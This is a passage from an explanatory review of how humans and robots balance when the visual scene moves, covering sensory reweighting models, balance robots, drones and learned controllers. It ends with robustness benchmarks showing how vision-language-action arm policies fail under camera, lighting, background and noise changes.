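Even a system with fixed weights takes time to settle after its input changes, so researchers can't measure a weight just by increasing the scene motion and watching the sway. Assländer and Peterka solved this by combining two motions. An irregular tilt of the scene or the floor switched between small and large about every half minute, to make the weights change. A regular tilt of 0.3 degrees stayed the same throughout, so any change in the response to it had to come from the balance system. To separate the responses, they repeated each trial with the regular tilt reversed. Adding the two records cancelled the response to the regular tilt, and subtracting one from the other isolated it.

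The table gives their average results for 14 young adults. The time constant is how long a change takes to become about 63 per cent complete after it begins.

| Large motion | Gain measured for | Gain: small motion → large motion | Time constant after an increase | Time constant after a decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Floor | 0.62 → 0.25 | 0.12 s | 0.64 s |
| Floor | Scene | 0.75 → 1.63 | 0.64 s | 2.5 s |
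| Scene | Scene | 0.20 → 0.05 | 0.13 s | 0.54 s |
| Scene | Floor | 1.02 → 1.27 | 4.9 s | 9.3 s |
| Scene, with the floor following the body | Scene | 1.06 → 0.29 | under 0.01 s | 0.63 s |

When one sense became unreliable, its weight fell and the other's rose. When the disturbance grew, most of these changes began about 0.5 to 0.8 seconds later and were then quick. They were slower when it shrank, regardless of whether a weight was rising or falling. In the second row, for example, the weight of vision rose quickly when the floor began to tilt more and fell slowly when the floor calmed down. This makes sense for safety, because someone who keeps trusting a wildly tilting floor may fall, but waiting to trust a calm floor again does little harm.

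Disturbing one sense may not always shift weight to the other. In *Asymmetric Sensory Reweighting in Human Upright Stance*, Logan, Kiemel and Jeka (2014) tilted a projected scene and the floor at the same time while 19 students stood. More floor motion raised the gain for vision, but more scene motion did not significantly change the response to the floor. Assländer and Peterka did find a small change in that response. Both results would make sense if vision had little weight to begin with, since discounting it would then add little to the weight on the ankles. Projected scenes may also move people less than real ones. Akçay and colleagues cite experiments in which a tilting virtual room caused less sway than a tilting real cabin, even when people felt fully immersed.

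Logan and colleagues also recorded the electrical activity of seven muscles. The gain of this activity changed with the size of the visual motion, as the gain of the sway did. This is evidence that the nervous system changes its commands, and that the loss of gain isn't due only to how joints and tendons behave in larger movements.

### Why does vision lose influence?

Sensory reweighting describes saturation well but doesn't explain why a larger motion should lower the weight. The usual explanation is that a sense that keeps indicating large, unexpected movements is an unreliable guide to the body's own motion, but this leaves open how the nervous system identifies which sense is wrong. One small result also doesn't fit the idea of a single weight, which should scale the response equally at all frequencies. When Assländer and Peterka added the tiny tilt to small floor motions, the responses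 at frequencies just above and below that of the tilt dropped. They had not expected this, and suggest that the nervous system may adjust different frequencies separately.

A rival model, disturbance estimation and compensation, uses detection thresholds instead of such adjustable weights. As Akçay and colleagues describe it, the nervous system estimates external disturbances to the body, such as a tilting floor, and counteracts them only once the estimate passes a threshold. When the visual scene moves, the eyes indicate movement but the inner ear indicates almost none. The body follows the scene until this disagreement passes the threshold, after which the nervous system cancels the excess and sway stops growing. The model also covers pushes and a sliding floor, and researchers have run it on humanoid robots.

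The 1995 experiment supports this idea. Patients with vestibular loss showed no saturation, as expected if the inner ear provides the comparison. When scene motions were too small to cause saturation in healthy people, the two groups swayed almost equally. Changing weights can also explain this similar sway, but only if healthy people give the inner ear almost no weight during small motions. A threshold explains it without further assumptions.

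The timing is harder to explain with thresholds. Signals take 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to pass through the balance system, according to earlier studies that Assländer and Peterka cite, but the weights didn't start to change for 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. A threshold also doesn't obviously explain why some changes take several seconds after the motion shrinks. Assländer and Peterka don't rule thresholds out. They note that intuition is a poor guide to feedback systems this complex and that simulations are needed.

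Dokka and colleagues treat balance as Bayesian inference, which combines current evidence with prior expectations. People standing still sway slowly. Their surroundings usually move slowly too, but sometimes move fast, as a passing car does. Slow visual motion is therefore probably caused by one's own sway, but fast visual motion probably isn't.

Their assumptions lead to the power law in a few steps. Suppose vision measures the relative speed $s$ exactly. If the body is moving at speed $b$, the scene must account for $s-b$. Let the probability of a body speed follow a bell curve of width $\sigma$, and let the probability of a scene speed $e$ fall off as $\exp(-c\,e^p)$. The most probable $b$ is the one that minimises

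$$\frac{b^2}{2\sigma^2}+c\,(s-b)^p$$

When $s$ is much larger than $b$, the solution is approximately $b=\sigma^2cp\,s^{p-1}$, and the gain $b/s$ is proportional to $s^{p-2}$. A bell curve for scene motion ($p=2$) gives a constant gain. The exponent of −0.78 in healthy people corresponds to a $p$ of about 1.2, a distribution in which fast scene motion is less surprising than under a bell curve. The approximation fails near zero speed, where it would make the gain infinite.

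This model fit Dokka and colleagues' data from ten adults better than a constant gain, a response that levels off at a fixed speed, or a gain that is constant at first and then falls. However, they didn't test it against a full threshold model, and it has trouble explaining the patients' results. If patients differed only in having noisier signals from the inner ear, they should sway more than healthy people at every scene speed, but they do so only at high speeds. To explain this, Dokka and colleagues have to assume that patients expect fast surroundings less than other people do, perhaps because they avoid busy places. Cameras worn by patients could test this assumption, but until then, thresholds explain the patients' results more simply.

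A different Bayesian model needs no expectations about the scene. Wei, Stevenson and Körding (2010), in *The uncertainty associated with visual flow fields and their influence on postural sway*, first measured how well seven people could tell apart the speeds of two fields of moving dots. The smallest difference they could detect grew in proportion to the speed, a regularity called Weber's law. If the uncertainty of vision is $ks$ and the uncertainty of the other senses is $\sigma_n$, the standard way to combine them gives an estimated body motion of

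$$\hat x=\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_n^2+k^2s^2}\,s$$

The estimate rises with scene speed $s$, peaks at $s=\sigma_n/k$ and then falls. With illustrative values of $k=0.5$ and $\sigma_n=10$, scene speeds of 5, 20 and 80 give estimates of 4.7, 10 and 4.7. The same people then stood in front of the dots, which moved for 1.6 seconds at a time at randomly ordered speeds. Their sway increased with dot speed up to a middle speed and then decreased.

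Because the motions came in random order, people couldn't prepare for a fast one. A weight on vision that depends on the preceding half minute therefore can't explain the decline, although a very quick adjustment within each burst might. The result also conflicts with Dokka and colleagues' power law, in which sway keeps rising slowly. The two experiments used very different scenes, brief bursts of dots in one and a detailed room that moved for a minute in the other, so comparing them doesn't show which result is right.

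People also sway less in response to a moving scene when they know exactly when and how it will move, according to *Dual processing of visual rotation for bipedal stance control*. *Vestibular and Multi-Sensory Influences Upon Self-Motion Perception* describes a similar reduction when people control some aspect of the motion themselves. Inference can explain both reductions, because such knowledge makes it more probable that the scene moved, whereas a model with fixed thresholds would need an extra mechanism. But the inference can't be wholly conscious, since people also sway when they don't feel themselves move. *Effects of visually simulated roll motion on vection and postural stabilization* reports that they sway more when they do feel it.

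These accounts all keep Gibson's claim that people use vision to sense their own movement, but differ from him over how. Gibson held that the pattern of optic flow normally specifies what is moving, so no inference is needed. Reweighting is compatible with that view because it only adds other senses and adjusts how much each contributes. Disturbance estimation and Bayesian inference are further from it, because in both the nervous system infers a hidden cause from ambiguous signals.

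But all three usually reduce the scene to a single number, its tilt or speed, and Gibson was right that structure matters. *Modulation of Visually Evoked Postural Responses by Contextual Visual, Haptic and Auditory Information* describes an experiment by Bronstein and Buckwell in which a background slid sideways for two seconds. People who looked straight at it swayed in the same direction. When they looked at a stationary window frame in front of it, they swayed in the opposite direction, and when they looked through the frame at the background, they didn't sway. The background moved the same way each time, so a visual weight could explain why the sway differed in size but not why it reversed. To predict which way someone will sway, one also has to know where they are looking and what stands in front of the moving scene.

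## Do robots respond to a moving scene as people do?

Robots with hand-designed balance controllers have reproduced several features of human sway, but no published experiment seems to have put a robot with a learned balance policy in a moving room. The human experiments suggest five predictions for any controller whose balance corrections depend on camera images.

### Five predictions and how to refute them

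The false motion should make the robot lean or fall as the infants in the swinging room did, forward when the wall in front slides away and backward when it approaches. The prediction is wrong if the robot leans the same way whichever way the wall moves, or if it falls forward and backward equally often for each direction of wall movement.

The error should also grow with the weight of vision, because the lean in the pendulum equation is proportional to this weight as long as the stiffness stays the same. Testing this requires a measure of the weight that doesn't come from the sway itself, or the prediction becomes true by definition. In a hand-designed controller, experimenters can change the weight directly in the program, and the prediction fails if the sway doesn't change with it.

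On Gibson's account, scene motion that resembles self-motion should affect balance more than changes in colour or texture do. Repainting the walls doesn't change the optic flow, so it should barely affect balance as long as a pattern is still visible. A robot that leans or falls as much after repainting as when the walls slide would refute this prediction. A trained network may well behave this way, because its weights fit the colours used in training, and an unfamiliar colour could disturb its output even if the optic flow stays the same.

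People discount large scene motions, but a controller that can't reweight its senses should lean in proportion to the scene until it falls. Suppose a robot's centre of mass is 97 centimetres above its ankles and its toes reach 15 centimetres in front of them. It can't hold a forward lean of more than about nine degrees, so with a fixed visual gain of 0.9, a ten-degree tilt of the scene should make it fall. If it stays up, the prediction is wrong, unless the program clips large inputs, which limits sway much as reweighting does. The human mechanism may include something similar. In the model from *Is it me or the train moving?*, the nervous system reconstructs the movement of the surroundings and corrects for it, but a "dead zone" blocks the correction at slow speeds. Experiments with moving scenes confirmed the particular distortions in sway that the model predicts.

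Finally, if robots respond as people do, moving images should make them fall more often than blank ones. People sway twice as much with their eyes closed, according to *Postural adjustment as a function of scene orientation*, but healthy adults don't usually fall, whereas the infants in the swinging room fell in a third of all trials. Researchers have given humanoids blank images, and a robot that fell more often with these than with moving images would refute the prediction.

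A blank image is not always equivalent to closed eyes. If the controller computes zero motion from a black image and keeps its weights, the visual signal indicates that the body is still, and only the share $1-w$ of the corrective torque remains, where $w$ is the weight of vision. With a stiffness of 1.3 $mgh$, the robot falls if $w$ is more than about 0.23. A fair test therefore has to signal to the controller that vision is missing.

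### Drones that follow the floor

Many small drones hold their position by optic flow. A sensor under the drone combines a tiny camera with a chip that measures how far the image of the floor shifts between frames. *BatMobility* (2023) calls this the most common and cheapest way for small drones to stabilise themselves without satellite positioning. The quadrotor in *Onboard Flight Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2012) uses the flow directly, adjusting its movement until its horizontal speed appears to be zero.

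If a drone at height $h$ moves at speed $v$ over a floor that moves at speed $u$, the flow is approximately

$$\omega = \frac{v-u}{h}$$

The controller reduces $\omega$ to zero, which happens when the drone's velocity $v$ equals the floor's velocity $u$. Over a floor moving at 20 centimetres a second, the drone should therefore drift at the same speed and in the same direction, which is a visual gain of one. An error in the measured height changes how quickly the drone reaches this speed, but not the speed itself.

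The drone's other sensors offer little protection. Its gyroscopes and accelerometers measure rotation and acceleration, which are the same at a steady speed as in a hover. A leaning person has a more lasting cue, because gravity keeps pulling on the ankles throughout the lean. But the drone should only drift, not fall, because a separate control loop normally keeps it level using the gyroscopes and accelerometers.

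All of this is inferred from how the controller works, not from a moving-floor experiment. *BatMobility* lists failures in darkness and over floors without visible texture, such as smooth concrete. In both cases the input is missing, which software can detect because there is nothing to track. A patterned carpet sliding under the drone would provide plenty to track, so the software would get a clear but incorrect measurement.

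### A biped that reweights its senses

Klein, Lewis and colleagues (2011) built human-like reweighting into a two-legged robot. It had a camera to measure optic flow, a gyroscope in place of the inner ear, and pressure sensors in its feet. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, turned the sensors' signals into one estimate of the body's movement.

Such a filter repeats the same steps many times a second. It first predicts the current lean $\theta_p$ from the last estimate and a model of how the body moves, along with the variance $P$ of that prediction, which expresses its uncertainty. It then compares the prediction with each measurement $z_i$, multiplies each difference by a weight, and adds the results to the prediction. In the simplest version, where every sense measures the lean directly and their errors are independent, the new estimate is

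$$\hat\theta=\theta_p+\sum_i g_i\,(z_i-\theta_p),\qquad g_i=\frac{1/R_i}{1/P+\sum_j 1/R_j}$$

Here $R_i$ is the noise variance of sense $i$, so noisier senses get smaller weights. An ordinary filter uses fixed values of $R_i$. Klein and colleagues used an adaptive filter, which estimates the noise and recalculates the weights while the robot runs.

Suppose that the prediction and all three senses each start with a variance of 1. Each sense then has a weight of 0.25. If the variance of vision rises to 9, its weight falls to about 0.04 and the weights of the gyroscope and feet rise to 0.32, without a separate rule for transferring weight between senses.

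In tests like those used on people, the robot reproduced several features of human sway. It automatically adjusted how much weight it gave each sense, and it did so faster when a disturbance grew than when it shrank, as people do. The timing of its sway relative to the disturbance did not change as the disturbance grew.

Averaging alone could produce this asymmetry. Suppose the filter estimates noise as a running average with time constant $\tau$, and the true variance jumps from 1 to 9. The estimate reaches 2 after only $0.13\tau$, which already halves $1/R$. When the true variance drops back to 1, the estimate takes $2.1\tau$ to come down to 2. A sense's influence therefore falls to half its original value about 16 times faster than it recovers to that level. The same arithmetic would explain why people's visual weight rises quickly when the floor starts to tilt more, since the noise estimate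 for the ankles jumps. Explaining the asymmetry in people may therefore not require caution about falling, though that seems the natural explanation.

The robot provides weaker evidence about moving rooms. *Humanoid push recovery using sensory reweighting* (Maalouf, Elhajj and colleagues, 2017) describes the tests of earlier reweighting robots, including this one, as small sways of the platform under the robot. Those sways make sensing at the feet misleading rather than vision. A Kalman filter also relies on each sensor's errors averaging out to zero. Jerky scene motion looks like noise and should lower the weight given to vision, but a wall that drifts slowly and steadily adds a constant error that may barely increase the measured noise. How well the filter works would then depend on how strongly the other senses contradict the drift.

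Maalouf and colleagues also point out that the biped worked only at a preset distance from the visible scene and misjudged its sway at any other distance. Their robot, a 57-centimetre humanoid called NAO, avoided this problem by tracking landmarks to estimate its pose. The researchers hit the robot in the back with a swinging ball, ten times in each of seven conditions, while a guide rail protected it from damage.

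In normal light, the robot recovered with the camera alone. In the dark, the camera-only version computed a lean of zero throughout, applied almost no ankle torque and fell. This is the most extreme form of the blank-image problem described above, because this version relied entirely on vision. The version with both camera and gyroscope recovered in the dark because it gave vision less weight when the image was too dark or blurred.

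That safeguard would not help in a moving room, because a sharp, well-lit wall scores well on both brightness and blur whether or not it is sliding. Checking image quality protects the robot when vision is lost, but the robot can detect clear yet misleading images only by comparing vision with another sense.

### The Freiburg robots

Thomas Mergner and colleagues at the University of Freiburg have built several robots to test their model of human balance, called disturbance estimation and compensation. The robots undergo the same tests as human volunteers, in the same laboratory. Most have no vision. Hettich, Lippi and Mergner's *Human-like Sensor Fusion Mechanisms in a Postural Control Robot* describes a robot with ankle and hip joints that used an artificial inner ear and joint sensors. On a tilting platform, its responses resembled people's in their main characteristics. Its controller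 needed neither a full model of the body's mechanics nor the repeated calculations of a Kalman filter.

Lippi and Mergner (2017), in *Human-Derived Disturbance Estimation and Compensation (DEC) Method*, extended the controller to Lucy Posturob, which has 14 joints and "eyes" that provide no visual input. They note that disturbance estimation describes all experimental conditions with one set of parameters, whereas the independent channel model needs a different set for each. *Evidence in Support of the Independent Channel Model* showed that the latter model can also control a robot, using a Freiburg robot with locked hips and no vision.

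The exception is the robot of Akçay and colleagues, though it also had no camera. They stood it on a platform that slid irregularly over a range of 9.6 centimetres. They measured its sway with a motion-capture system in the room and fed the measurement to the controller as a substitute for vision. The robot's sway closely resembled people's, with and without this signal. But the signal was always correct, and moving the walls could not have changed it, so the experiment could not show how the robot would respond to false visual information.

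In the same study, when only the cabin around them moved and the floor stayed still, the seven volunteers barely swayed, much less than the model predicted. All of them said that the scene was moving, and none felt that they were moving themselves. Akçay and colleagues conclude that people suppressed the illusion, consciously or not, and that the jerky movement helped them do so. This can't be the whole explanation, because Stoffregen's volunteers swayed with a slowly moving room without feeling any motion of their own. A robot running this model would presumably sway more than a person in the same cabin.

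Engineers chose the equations for all of these balance controllers, and those in Freiburg took them from human experiments. A robot that sways like a person shows that the proposed mechanism can keep a real body upright with noisy sensors and imperfect motors. It doesn't show that a neural network trained to balance would learn the same mechanism, since others may also work.

### Has anyone tested a learned controller?

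The closest precedent is *Model-Based and Model-Free Approaches for Postural Control of a Compliant Humanoid Robot*, by Gay, van den Kieboom and colleagues. They trained a small neural network to balance a simulated COMAN, a humanoid 94.5 centimetres tall with springs in its joints. The program divided the camera image into quarters and averaged the optic flow in each, which gave eight numbers. The network used these to compute the speeds of 16 joints. A search algorithm tried different network weights, favouring those that kept the robot upright longest with the least lean.

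The researchers then stood the robot on a platform that rocked in two directions, with movements that grew to about eight degrees either way over 20 seconds. They ran 100 combinations of rocking frequencies and counted the runs in which the robot stayed up:

| Input to the network | Runs without a fall |
|---|---|
| No control | 14% |
| Gyroscope | 61% |
| Optic flow | 64% |
| Both | 75% |

Optic flow was about as useful as a gyroscope, and a trained network could use it without first measuring rotation from it. The range of training conditions mattered more than the choice of sensor. Training on six frequency combinations instead of three raised the gyroscope version from 61 to 90 per cent.

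Gay and colleagues moved the platform but not the scene, so all the optic flow came from the robot's real movement. In a moving room, the version that used only optic flow would have no other signal to contradict the false motion. It should follow the walls, and large wall movements should topple it.

A more recent drone also relies on learned vision to stay level. In *All Eyes, no IMU* (2025), a neural network estimates the drone's tilt and rotation from an event camera, whose pixels register changes in brightness. These estimates replace those from the inertial sensors and go to a conventional flight controller 200 times a second. Engineers designed the controller, so here too only the perception is learned. The drone could fly and hover this way, but the tests didn't include a scene that moved as if the drone were tilting. That would be an especially hard test because the network replaces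 the sensors that could expose a false tilt estimate.

Another experiment gave a learned walking policy a fixed visual error instead of false motion. *Learning Visual Locomotion with Cross-Modal Supervision* (2022) describes a robot that climbs stairs and keeps updating its vision from its own walking experience. When the researchers turned its camera by about 30 degrees, the robot stumbled and drifted, then adapted. After they turned the camera back, it needed two trials to readjust. Like the people with prisms, the robot could relearn the relation between image and movement, whereas a moving room provides no stable relation to learn.

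A policy trained on images may not use the motion in them. Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Perception in Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Objects*, trained simulated robots to walk, hop and swim from images alone. Policies that received two successive frames could have computed the motion between them, but they did worse than policies that received optic flow as a separate input. On harder tasks, such as catching a ball in three dimensions, the two-frame policies failed to learn. These were small networks, and larger ones may do better. If a policy doesn't use motion, a sliding wall shouldn't affect it, but a tilted wall still should, because tilt is visible in a single frame.

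### Needing an input to learn is not the same as relying on it

One might try to find out how much a policy relies on vision by training it without images and seeing whether it still learns. Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, show why this can mislead. Their learning program controlled the rotation of a cylinder in a channel of flowing water. In one task it had to increase the drag on the cylinder, and in the other to reduce it. Some runs received a detailed map of the water's movement behind the cylinder, measured with a camera. Others received only the drag, the last command and the motor's speed. (The "flow" here is the movement of water, not optic flow.)

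They trained the program ten times in each condition, for an hour each time. They also recorded the commands of the policies trained with the flow map and replayed them as fixed sequences, with no sensing at all. These are the average changes in drag:

| Task | Trained with flow map | Trained without it | Commands replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase drag | +25.5% | +1.8% | +23.2% |
| Reduce drag | −32.4% | −31.4% | −32.1% |

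Without the flow map, the program did not learn to increase drag in any run. Yet once a policy had found the right movements, the cylinder could repeat them almost as well with no feedback. Terpin and D'Andrea trace the difficulty to the start of each attempt. In 94 per cent of the runs they analysed, drag fell when the cylinder began to move, even if it later rose. When the program received only drag measurements, this early drop steered it away from movements that would eventually have worked. The flow map helped it get past this stage.

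A policy may therefore need images to learn a task but not to perform it. However, successful replay shows only that a fixed sequence of commands can complete the task, not that the policy ignores its inputs while running. Terpin and D'Andrea acknowledge this, and the online policy kept a small advantage over replay. Replay also removes the input entirely, whereas a false image still enters the network and can change its output, so it might make a robot fall even if its policy could work without vision.

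Their paper cites the moving-room studies of infants, but describes the comparison with human learning as one of method, not mechanism. It is weak evidence about balance, because they replayed the commands after letting the water settle and didn't test replay under disturbances. More importantly, a standing body is unstable in a way that average drag isn't. If its mass is concentrated one metre above the ankles, an uncorrected lean grows by a factor of $e$ about every 0.32 seconds, so a lean of a thousandth of a degree becomes ten degrees in about three seconds. A fixed sequence of commands can't keep such a body up for a minute. A balance policy must therefore use some kind of feedback, though how much of it comes from the camera is an open question.

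### A moving room for a learned policy

That question can be answered while the policy is running. Researchers could take a humanoid policy that converts images and proprioception directly into joint torques, and give it a short sequence in which all inputs correspond to a one-degree lean. The change in ankle torque gives the stiffness $K$. They would then repeat the sequence with only the images showing the lean. The change in torque should now be $wK$, and dividing it by $K$ gives $w$, the weight of vision. With both values, they could use the pendulum equation to predict the visual gain before running a moving-wall test.

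The next test is the moving room, first in simulation and then with a real robot in a harness. The floor stays still while the walls and ceiling tilt forwards and backwards by between half a degree and eight degrees, the range that Peterka used with people in 2002. The motion should be irregular so that a policy with memory can't learn to anticipate it. Much of the procedure already exists, because Mergner and Lippi (2018) proposed human balance tests as benchmarks for humanoids in *Posture Control*.

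Testing all five predictions requires several comparisons. Repainted walls would change the image without moving it, and small patches that slide in random directions would add motion that doesn't resemble self-motion. Blank images, with a signal for the policy to disregard them, would stand in for closed eyes. The researchers should record the size and direction of the lean as well as the falls.

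Researchers would also need to test policies trained in different ways. A policy trained with an accurate gyroscope in a room that never moves might learn to balance almost without vision. If it then failed to sway when the room moved, that would not count against the predictions, which apply only to controllers that use vision for balance. Policies trained with noisier gyroscopes should rely more on vision and therefore sway more. Another group should be trained in rooms that sometimes move. If those policies follow small motions but discount large ones, they have learned something like human reweighting. If they ignore the walls altogether, they have learned a different solution.

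## Which changes in the image cause robot arms and cars to fail?

Researchers have tested learned arm controllers far more thoroughly than learned balance controllers. In simulation, moving the external camera causes more failures than any other change to the image, and a new background usually causes the fewest. Tests on physical arms are few and small, and their results match the simulations for the camera but not for the background. The evidence on cars comes from crashes instead of experiments. A US regulator is investigating whether Tesla's driving software fails to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras.

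### Ten policies, seven changes

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate or a can of soup in a basket. On the unchanged tasks, eight of the ten succeeded in at least 85 per cent of runs. The researchers then generated 2,000 variants of the tasks for each of seven kinds of change. Earlier test sets, including Factor World and COLOSSEUM, varied simulated scenes similarly. COLOSSEUM, from 2024, covered objects, background, light and camera, but not image noise or the arm's starting pose.

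Four of the seven changes affect only the image. The camera change moves the external camera up to twice as far away, swings it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turns it on the spot by two to ten degrees. The light change alters the light's colour and direction, as well as the highlights and shadows. The background change puts new textures on the walls and table. The change called "noise" adds blur, fog, or distortion like that of textured glass. The other three affect the instruction, the objects on the table and the arm's starting pose.

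The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the models. OpenVLA is an early open VLA with seven billion weights, and OpenVLA-OFT is a later version that outputs several actions at once. The third is OpenVLA-OFT trained without a wrist camera. The fourth, $\pi_0$, learned from a wide mixture of robot data.

| Model | Nothing changed | Camera | Light | Background | Noise | Starting pose |
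|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 43.7 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 6.6 |

Averaged over all ten models, the camera change lowered success by 62 percentage points, noise by 40, light by 30 and a new background by 23. The camera change caused the largest drop in every model, but the order of the other three varied between models. Light lowered success by 72 points for OpenVLA and only 11 for OpenVLA-OFT. A new background lowered it by 65 points for WorldVLA and by less than three for OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera.

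Starting the arm in a different pose was nearly as harmful as moving the camera, with an average loss of 60 points, and it was more harmful for five of the ten models. The new pose changes the image, because the arm is visible, and it also changes the correct movement. But the camera, light and objects stay as they were in training. A policy that fails in this test has trouble with unfamiliar geometry even when the image is clear.

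The ranking depends on how large a change of each kind the researchers chose, and there is no common unit for comparing degrees of camera movement with strength of blur. A camera swing of 75 degrees is far more than an accidental knock would cause. With smaller camera movements and heavier blur, the order might have been different. Fei and colleagues sort their final 10,030 test tasks into five levels of difficulty, but they define the levels by how many of four models succeeded. Success therefore falls from level to level by definition, at least for those four models, and the levels don't measure how many degrees of movement a policy can tolerate.

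The ranking also depends on the training data. The researchers further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied cameras, lights, backgrounds and noise, but no varied starting poses. On the final test set, its success with a changed camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, slightly above its 89.3 per cent with noise. Its success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. The training cameras differed from the test cameras by just five degrees, so the model had already seen similar views. A moved camera is the most damaging change for policies that have mostly seen one viewpoint, but it is not necessarily the hardest change to learn.

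### What the policies take from the image

A background change may do little harm because many policies respond mainly to the objects they have to handle. When Fei and colleagues added extra objects to the table, five of the models performed almost as well as before. When they moved the target object instead, success fell sharply. The researchers conclude that the policies had memorised where the target usually is and had not learned to recognise it in other positions.

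Tests that changed the instructions support this. On one group of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scenes, such as butter instead of soup, the arm nearly always went for the original object. The scene alone triggered the movement that had followed it in training.

This also suggests that if the target has moved, the hand should tend to go to the target's old position. LIBERO-Plus doesn't measure this. In its examples of failed runs, it describes a moved camera, a new shadow and a blurred image as all causing a wrong estimate of where the target is, but it doesn't report whether the hand ended up to the left or right of the target, or how far away. The results are therefore good evidence about which changes cause failure, but they provide almost no evidence about the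 direction of the error.

### How much the wrist camera helps

When the external camera is moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 59.7 per cent of runs with a wrist camera and 16.8 per cent without one. The benchmark moves only the external camera, so the wrist view still matches the training data. The wrist camera also raises the success rate by 25 percentage points under image noise and by 18 under changed lighting. The versions with and without it perform almost equally when nothing changes, and equally with a new background. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment, although the researchers trained the version without a wrist camera separately.

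Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames to find out why some policies cope so well with changes in lighting. When all the images were black, success fell to nearly zero. When only the external camera's images were black, three policies that tolerate lighting changes still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of runs, so these policies can often finish the task with the wrist camera alone.

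The 43 to 67 per cent probably understates how well a policy can work from the wrist view, because a black frame is also an unfamiliar input that can disturb the network. A policy trained to work with one camera missing might do better. The same problem affects the test with all cameras black, as it did the blank images in the balance experiments. Still, the result of that test shows that these policies don't simply replay a fixed movement whatever the cameras show.

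Fei and colleagues explain the tolerance of lighting changes in the same way, saying that they mainly affect the external view while the close-up from the wrist stays fairly stable. The better evidence for this is that new lighting causes a loss of 27 points without a wrist camera, compared with 11 with one. The blackout test shows that the wrist view contains enough information for many runs, but it doesn't show that this view stays stable under new lighting, which reaches every camera.

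A second camera doesn't guarantee protection either. The model $\pi_0$ takes in several images, yet it succeeded in only 15.8 per cent of runs with a moved camera, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera. $\pi_0$-FAST, a closely related model that encodes its actions differently, succeeded in 66.4 per cent. Fei and colleagues credit the varied training data of both models for their robustness, but this can't explain the 50-point difference between them. Some training procedures apparently don't teach a policy to rely on the camera that hasn't moved.

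### Two changes at once

In a real workplace, the camera, the lighting and the table may all differ from those in training. Fei and colleagues therefore tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, with 2,000 runs for each condition. If two changes do harm independently, each one should remove the same fraction of the successes whether or not the other is present. With $s_0$ for the success rate when nothing changes and $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the rates under each change alone, the rate under both should be

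$$s_{AB}=\frac{s_A\,s_B}{s_0}$$

In this experiment, the success rate was 85.75 per cent with a new background and 57.3 per cent with a moved camera. Taking 97.1 per cent as the rate with nothing changed, the new background preserves 88 per cent of the successes and the moved camera 59 per cent. If the two effects were independent, the success rate with both changes would be $85.75\times57.3/97.1$, or about 50.6 per cent. The measured rate was 37.7 per cent, so roughly one run in eight failed because of the combination, beyond the failures the separate results predict.

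The same calculation gives a shortfall of about 3 to 13 points for all 15 pairs the researchers tested. In their statistical test, the departure from independence was significant for 12 of the pairs, and the other three all involved light. Testing changes one at a time therefore leads to overestimates of how well a policy will do when several changes occur together, even if the losses are multiplied correctly.

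Fei and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a sign that the network mixes different features of the scene in its internal representation, so that one disturbance makes it more sensitive to another. The 2026 conference version of *LIBERO-Plus* adds maps of the network's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image. In a task with a drawer, a new background scattered the attention, and noise moved it away from the drawer entirely. The two together scattered it even more. These are single examples, and attention maps do not reliably show what determined an action.

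A simpler explanation is that the errors from each change add up, without any mixing. Suppose a grasp works if the hand lands within two centimetres of the right place. If a moved camera shifts the hand by 1.5 centimetres and a new background shifts it by one centimetre in the same direction, the arm succeeds with either change alone but fails with both. This would produce a shortfall in any controller with a limited tolerance. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to record how far the hand misses, not only whether the task succeeds.

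### Newer models

More recent policies are much more robust, but moving the camera still lowers their success rate more than any other visual change. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) quotes success rates for $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$, of 96.9 per cent on the original tasks and 84.6 per cent overall on LIBERO-Plus. $\pi_0$ scored 53.6 per cent overall on LIBERO-Plus. With a moved camera, success rose from 13.8 per cent for $\pi_0$ to 72.0 per cent for $\pi_{0.5}$, and with a changed starting pose it rose from 6.0 to 76.6 per cent. Changes in light or background lower the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ by two points or less and noise lowers it by about ten, compared with 25 for a moved camera.

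Tsagkas and colleagues also tested their own model, w²VLA, and its results help explain why the camera matters so much. The model handles an object's location separately from the skill the arm should perform. A vision-language network with fixed weights compares each patch of the image with the target's name, producing a heat map that shows where the target is. The policy combines this map with a description of the skill, such as "pick up", and the arm's recent positions.

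The heat maps worked well with real objects but not with some of LIBERO's simulated ones, such as the "cream cheese", which is a plain blue box. For this test, Tsagkas and colleagues therefore took the objects' outlines directly from the simulator. The policy then succeeded in 88.6 per cent of runs with nothing changed. It succeeded in 87.0 per cent with changed light, 87.5 per cent with a new background and 88.1 per cent with noise, but only 9.8 per cent with a changed camera.

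The first three changes each lower performance by less than two points, but the test favours the model here, because blur and shadows can't corrupt an outline that comes from the simulator. The researchers attribute the robustness to handling location and skill separately. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the robustness comes from the perfect outlines instead.

With the camera in a new position, the policy that received perfect outlines still failed in nine runs out of ten. The outlines gave it the target's correct place in the new image, so it can't have failed because it didn't find the object. It had learned which movement goes with each place in the image, and this relation holds only for the original camera position. The same weakness presumably contributes to the other policies' failures, though they may also have trouble recognising objects from a new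 angle.

### Do physical arms fail in the same order?

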